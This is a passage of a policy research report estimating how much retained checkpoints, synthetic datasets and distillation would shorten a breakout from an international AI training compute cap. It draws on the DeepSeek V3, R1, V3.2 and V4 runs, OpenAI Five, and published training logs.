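accumulation: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²) × σ²/n

After ten generations, the error is 10 times the original under replacement and 1.55 times under accumulation. The error under accumulation never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the original, however many generations follow. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this limit to a wide family of statistical models.

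Accumulation gives later models more data, and training on all of it takes more compute. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation prevents collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but also constructs models that collapse severely despite it.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) gives a more pessimistic result, even for mixtures. It shows for simplified models that some harm generally remains unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that larger models can suffer more when the synthetic data differ markedly from real data. The dispute is partly about what counts as collapse. Dohmatob and colleagues compare a mixture with the same amount of purely real data, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether errors keep growing over many generations. Synthetic data can be somewhat worse than real data without causing errors that keep growing.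 *Position* (2025), an essay on the different meanings of model collapse, adds that the real share also falls towards zero under accumulation, yet the error stays bounded.

Pretraining experiments give mixed support to the pessimistic theory. Kang and colleagues found that textbook-style data often did harm, much as the theory predicts. They saw no such harm from rewritten text at any scale they tested, and their fitted curves imply a lower final loss for mixtures of rewritten and web text than for web text alone. They could not explain this by similarity to the test text, because Common Crawl's word frequencies were closer to that text's.

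A breakout would probably involve only one or two generations, with plenty of human text still available, so collapse is unlikely to prevent it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that the same loop can arise when developers repeatedly fine-tune a pretrained model on synthetic data. A party that updated its old checkpoint this way for years would need to keep including the original text. Yu and Xiong also got better results by keeping earlier rewritings. Their 400-million-weight model closed 79 percent of the gap between repetition and fresh text when they kept them, but 57 percent when they trained only on the latest.

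### What it costs to generate the text

As in distillation, producing a token takes about two FLOP per active weight (a weight the network uses for that token), and training on it takes about six. For one trillion tokens from a model with 50 billion active weights:

generation: 2 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² = 10²³ FLOP

training a model of the same size: 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² = 3 × 10²³ FLOP

If a checker or filter rejects some of the output, the developer has to generate more to end up with a trillion tokens.

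| Share of output kept | Generation | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10²³ FLOP | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| One in 4 | 4 × 10²³ FLOP | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| One in 100 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | about 10²⁵ FLOP |

Generating easy material takes less compute than training on it, but finding solutions to hard problems can take far more compute than training on those solutions. These figures exclude the compute for reading prompts and running the checker.

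In the fivefold breakout, a third of the 38 trillion training tokens might be synthetic. If a trillion-weight checkpoint wrote all the synthetic tokens, generation would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 5 percent of the run's compute. That would add 30 days on the 10,000 chips of the earlier example, running at full theoretical speed. A rewriting model with 1.7 billion weights would add about an hour and a quarter.

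Chips usually run far below full speed when they generate text, because a model writes one token at a time and the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. Niklaus and colleagues report about 9,200 tokens a second per H100 from a model with 1.7 billion weights. Counting only the tokens written, that uses about 3 percent of the chip's theoretical 16-bit speed. Their figures for REWIRE, an earlier dataset, imply about 4.5 percent for a 70-billion-weight generator. At 4 percent for generation and 40 percent for training, the trillion tokens in the first row of the table would take about three times as long to write as to train on. Larger batches and better software could narrow the gap, but a FLOP total understates the chip time that generation takes.

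### Datasets that outlast the model

As with stored teacher outputs, the compute used to make a synthetic dataset before a cap is not part of the new run's FLOP, although EU rules count some synthetic-data compute towards a model's total. The party can also still use the dataset after deleting the model that wrote it.

Developers have already built large datasets of this kind. Niklaus and colleagues published FinePhrase, which contains 486 billion tokens of rewritten web text. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for models from the American company Arcee. About 6.5 trillion were rewritten web text, 1 trillion were multilingual and 800 billion were code. At four bytes per token, the DatologyAI set would take up about 32 TB, less than three checkpoints of a trillion-weight model with their optimizer states.

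Rewritten text of this kind is convenient to have but easy to replace. Generating FinePhrase took about 14,700 chip-hours, or about an hour and a half on 10,000 chips. At the same speed, those chips could generate 8 trillion tokens in about a day. Published datasets are also available to everyone, so they give no particular advantage to a party that kept its old weights.

Checked solutions to hard problems would take much longer to replace. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the 50-billion-weight model would need 10²⁵ FLOP to generate a trillion tokens of solutions. That would take the 10,000 chips 12 days at full theoretical speed, or most of a year at 4 percent of that speed. A party that had deleted the model would first have to train another one capable of finding the solutions. An archive of these solutions could therefore preserve some of a deleted checkpoint's abilities, so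 an agreement that required parties to destroy only weights would leave some of the head start intact.

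## What developers have done with their earlier models

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights and many of its costs, built its first reasoning models on a base model it already had. It later changed the design of a trained network without starting over, then pretrained new networks for its next generation. These decisions provide evidence at a larger scale than the experiments, since DeepSeek-V3 took nearly five times as much compute as the largest base model in the tests of continued pretraining. But a company that reuses weights rarely does a second training run from random weights for comparison, so its choices show only roughly how much it saved. Companies with closed models publish less, so outsiders mostly have to estimate which earlier models those were built from.

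### Reinforcement learning on an unchanged base model

DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, is a mixture of experts with 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2,664,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, and finished pretraining in just under two months. Extending the model to longer texts took another 119,000 chip-hours, and post-training took 5,000. These figures exclude earlier research, trial runs, and the compute for an early reasoning model whose skills DeepSeek distilled into V3.

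A month later, DeepSeek described R1 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The first version, R1-Zero, started from the V3 base model and learned by reinforcement learning alone, without any worked examples. For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program checked them. The training algorithm then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

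Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are right. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing about correctness from the question.

The base model matters because reinforcement learning needs some right answers to learn from. At the start of this training, DeepSeek's V3 base model solved 15.6 percent of the problems on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students. When a model solves a problem that often, 93 percent of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one right answer. When it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 600 does. A network with random weights would almost never produce a right answer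 to learn from. DeepSeek's researchers think V3's pretraining text helped because it contained a lot of mathematics, code and written-out reasoning.

R1-Zero's AIME score rose to 77.9 percent, or 86.7 percent with a majority vote over 16 answers. It scored 75.8 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 59.1 percent for the finished V3. But it mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning and scored lower than V3 on MMLU-Pro, at 68.9 percent compared with 75.9 percent.

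To fix this, DeepSeek went back to V3's base model, trained it on a few thousand readable examples, and applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to produce a larger set of examples. Then it returned to V3's base, trained it on the larger set, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. In all, DeepSeek started from the same checkpoint three times, and twice chose it over a newer model that had already learned to reason. The final R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME and 84.0 on MMLU-Pro, but its GPQA score of 71.5 was lower than R1-Zero's.

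R1 was only slightly better than V3 at software engineering. Testing each attempt took so long that DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on a large scale for these tasks. A party with an old base model would likewise gain most on tasks where it could check answers quickly and automatically.

DeepSeek used 101,000 chip-hours to train R1-Zero, 5,000 to prepare training examples, and 41,000 to train R1 itself. The total of 147,000 is 5.5 percent of the chip-hours used to pretrain V3. DeepSeek ran the reinforcement learning on 512 chips. With that many, a party that had the V3 base checkpoint could repeat the whole process in about 12 days, while a party starting from random weights would need about 238 days. The checkpoint would save 95 percent of the chip time. Both parties would also need to know the method, which DeepSeek had first tried on a smaller model.

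### How many FLOP the reinforcement learning took

Converting R1's chip-hours to FLOP requires some assumptions. By the usual six FLOP per active weight per token, V3's pretraining took

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This works out to about 343 trillion FLOP per second per chip over 2,664,000 chip-hours, or 35 percent of the chip's theoretical 16-bit speed. At the same speed, R1's 147,000 chip-hours would come to 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is probably far too high, because chips spend much of their time in reinforcement learning generating answers, which uses them inefficiently.

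Counting tokens avoids this problem. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or 5.3 million answers. Assume that the average answer had 8,000 tokens and that each token took ten FLOP per active weight: two to write it, six to train on it, and two to run a reference copy of the model, which limits how far training can drift. Then R1-Zero took

(5.3 × 10⁶) × 8,000 × 10 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) = 1.6 × 10²² FLOP

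The last column of the table scales the token counts up to the whole R1 project in proportion to chip-hours.

| Assumption | R1-Zero | Whole R1 project |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens per answer | 1.6 × 10²² FLOP | 2.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Every answer at the maximum length | 7.8 × 10²² FLOP | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Same chip speed as in pretraining | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP |

The maximum length was 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. The token counts don't account for the extra work of handling very long answers. On the first assumption, the chips ran at about 4 percent of their theoretical 16-bit speed, which is close to what Niklaus and colleagues' figures imply for text generation.

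The reinforcement learning took 5.5 percent as much chip time as pretraining but perhaps only 0.7 percent as many FLOP. By the first estimate, the whole project used well under the 10²³ FLOP that Scher and colleagues would allow for further training of an existing model.

### Changing the design of a trained network

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a larger change to an existing model. DeepSeek started from the base model of V3.1-Terminus, the last version of V3.1. That model compared each token with every earlier token, so the computation grew with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek added a small component, the indexer, which selects 2,048 earlier tokens to compare each token with.

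To make the change, engineers first froze the old weights and trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to predict which earlier tokens the old network attended to. They then trained the whole network on 943.7 billion tokens so that it could adapt to attending only to the tokens the indexer selected. If V3.1 has as many active weights as V3, the second step took 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 6 percent of the compute used to pretrain V3. At V3's rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, it would have taken 170,000 chip-hours, and probably more because the texts were long.

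The experimental release, V3.2-Exp, performed about as well as V3.1-Terminus while using much less compute on long texts. DeepSeek drew the text for both steps from the same mix as before, so it had little reason to expect new abilities. It switched a trained network to a new attention design using about 6 percent of the original pretraining compute. This suggests that β, the share of new methods' benefit that an old network can use, can stay high through some changes of architecture, although DeepSeek replaced only one component.

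The larger gains came from post-training, for which DeepSeek budgeted more than 10 percent of the cost of pretraining. It trained copies of the same base model to specialize in fields such as mathematics, programming and web search, and used their outputs to train one general model. It then applied more reinforcement learning, using more than 1,800 practice environments and 85,000 prompts. DeepSeek reports that V3.2 performs comparably to GPT-5, and that a variant trained to reason at greater length reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

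| Stage | Starting weights | Chip-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | Random | 2,664,000 | V3 base model, 15.6% on AIME before reinforcement learning |
| V3 long texts and post-training | V3 base | 124,000 | 59.1% on GPQA |
| R1-Zero | V3 base | 101,000 | 77.9% on AIME, 75.8% on GPQA |
| R1, with its training examples | V3 base | 46,000 | 79.8% on AIME, 71.5% on GPQA |
| V3.2 continued pretraining | V3.1-Terminus base | about 170,000 (estimate) | Similar scores, cheaper on long texts |
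| V3.2 post-training | V3.2 base | over 266,000 (estimate) | Comparable to GPT-5, according to DeepSeek |

The last estimate assumes that DeepSeek's 10 percent refers to the pretraining of V3. If so, post-training compute grew from 0.2 percent of pretraining compute for V3 to 5.5 percent for R1 and more than 10 percent for V3.2. As post-training grows, starting from a base model saves a smaller share of the total. The saving is still 91 percent when post-training takes 10 percent as much compute as pretraining, as in the earlier example, but it would fall to half if the two took equal compute. A party that kept the fully post-trained weights might save more, although DeepSeek went back to the V3 base more than once, which suggests that the post-trained weights are a less convenient starting point.

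### Starting again for V4

For the next generation, DeepSeek pretrained two new base models. It changed the attention mechanism again, redesigned the connections between layers, and adopted the Muon optimizer (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Flash has 284 billion weights, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. DeepSeek almost certainly started both from random weights, because neither is the same size as V3 and each was trained on more than twice as many tokens.

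V4-Pro's pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the six-FLOP rule, three times as much as V3's. If all of V3's training had carried over and methods had not improved, starting from V3's weights could have saved a third of that compute. But V3 was about a year and a half old. If methods had become three times as efficient each year, a new run could have matched V3 with 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, so V3's weights could have saved only 6.5 percent of V4-Pro's compute. Few engineers would accept the limits of an old design for a saving that small.

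V4-Flash is direct evidence of how quickly V3 lost value. Its pretraining took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter less than V3's, yet its base model beat V3.2's on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's internal tests. A party without the old weights could therefore have surpassed them with less compute than DeepSeek originally used. Methods may have improved by more than this comparison shows, since DeepSeek did not look for the smallest run that would match V3.2.

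DeepSeek carried over a great deal of knowledge from V3 to V4. V4 keeps V3's general mixture-of-experts approach and multi-token prediction, and it uses V3's settings wherever V4's report does not specify others. A party that deleted its weights could still reuse this kind of knowledge if it kept its records.

DeepSeek also had a commercial reason to start again. With a million tokens in its context, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much compute as V3.2 to produce each new token, and a tenth of the memory to keep track of earlier ones. These savings matter most to a company with many users. A party that wanted one powerful model for its own use would care less about them, though they would still help when the model generated answers for reinforcement learning.

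### GPT-5 and the larger model OpenAI already had

The evidence on closed models is weaker. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5's final training run very likely took less compute than that of GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, though the exact figures are uncertain. If Epoch AI is right, OpenAI built its next flagship on a smaller model even though it already had a checkpoint trained with more compute.

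Epoch AI attributes this to advances in post-training. Until late 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. New reinforcement-learning methods for reasoning then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a model that cost $20 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train could replace one that cost $200 million and $2 million.

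After this discovery, a party with no checkpoint could match the $202 million model for $22 million, so the large checkpoint became much cheaper to replace. A party that already held the smaller base model would pay only the last $2 million, saving 91 percent. A cap that did not restrict post-training research would allow more discoveries of this kind.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 because it had neither the time nor the compute. Reinforcement learning takes many trial runs, and a larger model needs more computation for each answer. OpenAI was also losing ground to Anthropic in coding and wanted to release something soon. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI doubts that this was decisive, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

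In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, Epoch AI's Josh You adds another possible reason. He believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, though this is an outsider's belief about the company's private judgement. If he is right, this is another case in which the FLOP used to train a checkpoint overstated its value.

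OpenAI made this choice while competing in a market, and only some of its reasons would apply to a breakout from a cap. A party that expects other governments to react within weeks or months is also short of time, and might likewise choose the model on which it can run the most trials. But it has no customers to serve and no release date to meet, and it might have had years under the agreement to prepare its questions, checkers and methods on small models. The largest old checkpoint could therefore be a better choice for that party than it was for OpenAI in 2025.

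Epoch AI also cautions that the final run is only part of the cost. It estimates that OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even as the final run shrank. A retained checkpoint saves compute in the final run but does little to reduce the experiments needed to design that run. Epoch AI expected the smaller final runs to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total.

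### OpenAI Five and Rerun

An older OpenAI project allows a rare comparison between a model that engineers kept modifying and one they trained from random weights. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which learned by playing against itself in Dota 2, a video game where two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions.

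The team trained a single network of about 159 million weights from June 2018 to April 2019. During that time, the game's publisher changed the rules, and the engineers gave the network new information and actions and altered its structure. To avoid starting again after every change, they enlarged or rearranged the network so that, as far as possible, it played exactly as before, and then continued training. They called this surgery and did it more than twenty times, with many failed attempts in between. One change came eight days before the championship match, too late to start a new run.

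After the match, the team trained a second network, Rerun, from random weights, using only the final version of the game and the training code.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Repeated surgery on one network | Random weights |
| Compute in petaflop/s-days | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
| Compute in FLOP | 6.7 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

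(A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.)

Berner and colleagues give Rerun's dates as 18 May to 12 June 2019, but also say it took two months. The longer figure fits better with the rest of the paper. Finishing Rerun in 26 days would have required an average of 5.8 petaflop/s, but OpenAI Five averaged only 4.3 petaflop/s over 180 days of actual training, on a system that was never smaller than Rerun's.

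At first sight, Rerun is a strong argument against the value of retained checkpoints. It was trained from scratch with a fifth of the compute that had gone into OpenAI Five, and it became a better player. C₀ for the final OpenAI Five, as defined earlier, was therefore at most 150 petaflop/s-days, however much compute the project had recorded. Berner and colleagues also found that the old network had levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun reached, while Rerun was still improving when they stopped it. Some of the damage from earlier versions seems to have stayed in the old network's weights.

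But the team could train Rerun with so little compute only because of what it had learned while working on OpenAI Five. Using a simple calculation, the team estimated that restarting after each of twenty major changes would have taken 40 months instead of 10. The real saving was probably smaller, since the team would likely have made fewer changes if each one had required a restart. Having a skilled agent also let the engineers test ideas quickly. In one experiment, they continued training an agent with more weight on rewards further in the future, and it beat the version it had started from, so an old network could still benefit from a better setting.

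A party that breaks out of the cap with a tested method and a clear target may do well to train a new model from scratch, as OpenAI did with Rerun. If it still has to find out what works, continuing from an old model, as OpenAI did with OpenAI Five, would let it try many more ideas in the same time. This comparison comes from a small network that learned a game, and OpenAI never tested whether the old network could have caught up with Rerun if given another 150 petaflop/s-days of training.

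### Learning from a rival's model

A developer can also benefit from another developer's old model. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on outputs from its Claude models. Epoch AI says MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens this way.

DeepSeek had addressed a related suspicion about OpenAI's models a year earlier, in *DeepSeek-R1*. It said that it had not deliberately included text from OpenAI's models in V3's pretraining data, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers from them. This does not answer Anthropic's later accusation, but it does show how a developer can unintentionally train a model on a rival's output.

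DeepSeek's published experiments show how little compute such training can take. The company fine-tuned Qwen base models from Alibaba and Llama models from Meta on 800,000 examples produced while making R1, which made each of these older models much better at reasoning. Epoch AI estimates that this kind of distillation uses around 4 billion tokens. For a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, one pass over that much text takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.02 percent of the compute used to pretrain V3. After fine-tuning, that model scored 72.6 percent on AIME, compared with 79.8 percent for R1 itself. The smallest fine-tuned model, with 1.5 billion weights, scored only 28.9 percent.

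These results overstate the general benefit, because distilled reasoning helps most in mathematics. Epoch AI finds an implied saving in pretraining compute of several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH, a set of competition problems. It tentatively guesses that, across a broad range of abilities, training on a stronger model's outputs reduces the compute a developer needs several-fold, but less than tenfold. Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than in general use. Epoch AI doubts that copying alone can produce broad reasoning ability, so the developer would still have to build practice environments and run its own reinforcement learning.

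In all these cases, the student was catching up with a teacher already ahead of it. Epoch AI thinks that a developer needs its own innovations to overtake the leaders, though catching up cheaply makes this easier. A party that was behind and planning a breakout could use a rival's model to reach the lawful frontier. It would then have as far to go as a party that had held a frontier checkpoint from the start. It would not need to steal the weights if the public could still use the model. The rival could prevent this by keeping its strongest models to itself or choosing its customers, but a treaty that limited only training would not require it to.

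## Engineering reports: what work a checkpoint spares and what remains

Savings in FLOP cover only the final training run, and developers spend most of their research compute on other work, such as small experiments, debugging and models they never release. A checkpoint contains some of the results of that work. But a team that trains it further still has to prepare data, keep thousands of chips running and test the new model, and published training logs show that much can go wrong.

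### Research compute beyond the final run

Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and training compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of models it released or announced. The $5 billion total comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, so it includes a projection for the last quarter. The cost of the final runs is less certain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives about $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives about $1.2 billion.

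Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that their final runs also took less than a quarter of that spending. According to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), the main pretraining run for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, took 276,480 chip-hours, and tests and debugging took another 161,280.

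The last column of the table applies these proportions to the fivefold breakout, where a fully reusable checkpoint replaces a fifth of the final run.

| Developer or project | Final runs' share of the total | Share of the total a checkpoint would save |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | 1.9% |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 2.5% |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 4.5% |
| SmolLM3 (chip-hours, pretraining only) | 63% | 13% |

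The company rows understate the value of a checkpoint to a party that wants a single model. OpenAI's research budget also covered a video model and basic research, which a breakout could skip. Denain and Wu also point out that experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, so final runs take a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. The SmolLM3 row probably better matches a party with a tested method, since the team was scaling up a recipe that had worked for its previous model. That row leaves out post-training and everything the team had learned from earlier projects.

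Epoch AI concludes that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final runs, despite learning from the leaders. A party that copies known methods should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits this expectation, but Z.ai's share does not, and MiniMax's falls to about 12 percent if its video models are left out of the final runs.

### What the weights already contain

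Some of a developer's decisions are visible in a finished checkpoint. Marin, an open project that publishes its experiments as it goes, ran separate tests to choose a tokenizer, a learning-rate schedule and a network type, according to its *Selected Experiment Reports*. Anyone who downloads its 32-billion-weight model gets the tokenizer and can see the network's design, including the 64 layers and the 40 attention heads in each. The learning rate and the mix of training text are not visible in the weights, so an outsider depends on what the developer published.

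A checkpoint also reduces the compute needed for some new experiments. To choose text for the later stages of SmolLM3, Hugging Face took a checkpoint that had seen about 7 trillion tokens and trained copies of it on 50 billion tokens of different mixes. Marin ran similar tests on its 8-billion-weight model and found that adding more supposedly high-quality text, such as scientific papers, made the model worse at most tasks unless the mix also included worked examples of tasks. Each test took a tiny fraction of the compute used in the original training. A party without a checkpoint could not run such tests until its own training was well advanced.

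### Hardware failures

In late 2021, Meta trained OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights, on 992 Nvidia A100 chips. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures and estimates more than 70 automatic ones. Engineers replaced over 100 machines in two months. Meta also published the on-call engineers' 114-page logbook. Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, calculates from the run's total FLOP and reported speed that the job was running only 52 to 59 percent of the time. The true figure may be higher, because the reported speed was a maximum.

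The loss also diverged several times, rising without coming back down. The team recovered by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate. The team had little opportunity to find better settings beforehand. According to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, course notes on the logbook, it had 1,024 chips for three months, and settings that worked on small models did not always suit the large one. Someone starting from the finished OPT weights would skip those divergences, although a new run could have its own, and hardware failures would continue at the same rate.

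Larger clusters fail more often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions over 54 days of Meta's largest Llama 3 run, which used 16,384 H100s. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults accounted for 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions.

At the same rate per chip, the 10,000 chips of the running example would have about 2,800 unexpected interruptions in a 584-day run from random weights, 2,200 in the 467-day run from a fully reusable checkpoint, and fewer than 60 in 12 days of post-training. The rate varies widely. *TrainMover* (2024) cites another Meta figure of one failure every 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 chips, which is several times the rate per chip used here.

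Good tools and experience can limit the lost time. Meta kept Llama 3 training productively more than 90 percent of the time despite interruptions, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance reached 97 percent over three months on 9,600 chips. Raising productive time from 55 to 90 percent shortens a run by 39 percent, about twice what a fully reusable checkpoint saves when the target needs five times the checkpoint's compute. A state with old weights and an inexperienced team could easily be slower than an experienced company starting from scratch.

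New clusters are especially troublesome. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training models with 2, 7 and 40 billion parameters on a machine that had not yet entered regular service. The team expected more faulty chips because the machine was new, and had to make time for maintenance and performance tests. A party that assembled a cluster for a breakout would have to deal with faulty chips, maintenance and testing even if it started from a retained checkpoint.

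Smaller runs have the same problems on a more manageable scale. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week on 480 chips, and a single failed chip forced the whole job to restart. The team kept four spare machines and saved 360 checkpoints, so each restart lost little work.

### Faults in the software and data

SmolLM3 was meant to train on 11 trillion tokens with 384 H100s for about a month. Within hours of launch, its training speed collapsed. The 24 TB of training text had overfilled the shared storage system, which kept moving files to slower storage and fetching them back. Engineers copied the text to drives inside each machine, but the speed still dropped occasionally. They traced these drops to the data loader, the program that feeds text to the chips, which was building an index that grew with the planned length of the run.

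The replacement loader read long files in order, so one poor file could fill a batch and make the loss jump. Reshuffling the text took about an hour. Someone continuing from the finished weights could have run into all three problems, because they came from the storage, the loader and the length of the run.

Hugging Face found a fourth problem after 1 trillion tokens, when the model was performing worse than SmolLM2 had at the same point, even though SmolLM2 had only 1.7 billion weights. The software split each layer between two chips and had used the same random seed on both, so the starting weights on the two chips were correlated. The team found and fixed the bug within a day of noticing the gap, then restarted from random weights. Resetting and debugging took 46,080 chip-hours in all, 17 percent of the main run.

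A team starting from finished weights would never meet this bug, because it doesn't draw random starting weights. The loss curve had looked normal, but the scores of saved SmolLM2 checkpoints revealed the problem. Old checkpoints are therefore useful for checking a new run even when the new network reuses none of their weights.

Marin struggled longer with its 32-billion-weight model, whose loss spiked repeatedly. After 80,000 steps and 2.7 trillion tokens, the spikes became unmanageable. Engineers had already tried limiting the size of updates and skipping suspicious ones. They then rebuilt the optimizer state, which helped for a few thousand steps, and tried the Muon optimizer, which eventually failed too.

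The fix that worked was QK-Norm, a change to the architecture that rescales the numbers the attention mechanism compares so that they cannot grow too large. Engineers added it to the existing network and kept the old weights. The loss rose at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared. Anyone starting from the 80,000-step checkpoint would have inherited the instability, which the finished weights no longer have.

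Near the end of the run, Marin also mistakenly used an outdated copy of a dataset that contained questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Its shuffling method also fed the model stretches of similar text. Marin discarded the final stage, which had used 1.07 trillion tokens, equal to 17 percent of the finished model's training tokens, and repeated it from a checkpoint saved just before. On the second attempt, the model's GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1 percent, and its score on a programming test rose from 29.3 to 42.7 percent. A team with only the flawed final weights could not have gone back this way, which is a practical reason to keep intermediate checkpoints.

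### What a team needs to resume training

A training course from Argonne National Laboratory (2026), based on runs on the lab's supercomputers, covers preparing data, splitting a model across chips, recovering from failures and restarting automatically, none of which comes with the weights.

With its optimizer state and master copy, the trillion-weight model takes up 14 TB, enough to fill the memory of 175 H100s with 80 GB each before they process any text. The team needs code that loads the weights, divides them correctly and keeps the chips synchronized. Public software can do much of this. Hugging Face lists the public training framework Megatron-LM as proven on Kimi K2, Moonshot's trillion-weight model. An unusual architecture may need new code, and an error in splitting a model can go unnoticed for a trillion tokens, as the SmolLM3 seed bug did.

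The tokenizer has to match the weights exactly, because each token has its own row of numbers in the network. Developers normally publish this small file with the model. Training text is harder to replace, though the public collections that supplied most of SmolLM3's English web text held 5.1 trillion tokens.

A team can follow published examples of re-warming the learning rate. Marin raised the rate tenfold over 2,000 steps, or about 25 billion tokens, when it resumed training its 8-billion-weight model. The loss rose briefly and then settled slightly below its earlier level.

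Reinforcement learning requires practice environments and checkers, such as the 1,800 environments DeepSeek used for V3.2. These are separate from the weights, and a party aiming at new abilities would need harder ones. Published methods make the rest of post-training easier. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* reports that one researcher reproduced a full post-training sequence, including reinforcement learning, on a single machine within weeks. This is the company's own account, and the researcher was following an open recipe, which is easier than improving on the best existing model.

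The team also needs reliable tests. Hugging Face had not finished some of its post-training tests when it began training, and one for long texts was ready only a few days before release. Staff discovered by chatting with the model that a bug had deleted all system messages, which tell a model how to behave, from the training examples.

Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough compute could now pretrain a model like Llama 3. For BLOOM, an earlier model the same size as OPT, dozens of contributors spent a year building the software, tokenizer and text collection. Public tools have since removed much of that labour for everyone, so a checkpoint saves less of it than it would have a few years ago.

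### The original team and the downloader

A model's original developer can usually restart it with code that already works, and knows which settings failed. When Marin lost access to its first chips, it moved the 32-billion-weight run to an older type of chip. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that the move needed only a slight change to how the software saved memory.

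A party that has only downloaded weights must first set up its own software and check that the model reproduces its published scores. Then it has to find suitable text and a learning rate that works. It could do without the optimizer state, but it would be worse off without the logs, which record why the developer made each change.

The gap between the two is small for unusually open models such as Marin's or Ai2's, and largest for models whose developers publish the weights but little else.

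### When old weights are a burden

Some inherited faults take little training to fix. Marin's 32-billion-weight run needed about 10 billion tokens to recover after engineers added QK-Norm. In the 8-billion-weight run, engineers noticed after 2.7 trillion tokens that their method of marking each token's position was outdated. They switched to the newer one and saw only a brief spike in the loss. A new tokenizer would be a bigger change, because the network would have to relearn the numbers attached to each token. A party that kept a tokenizer poorly suited to its language would need more tokens, and so more compute, for every page of text.

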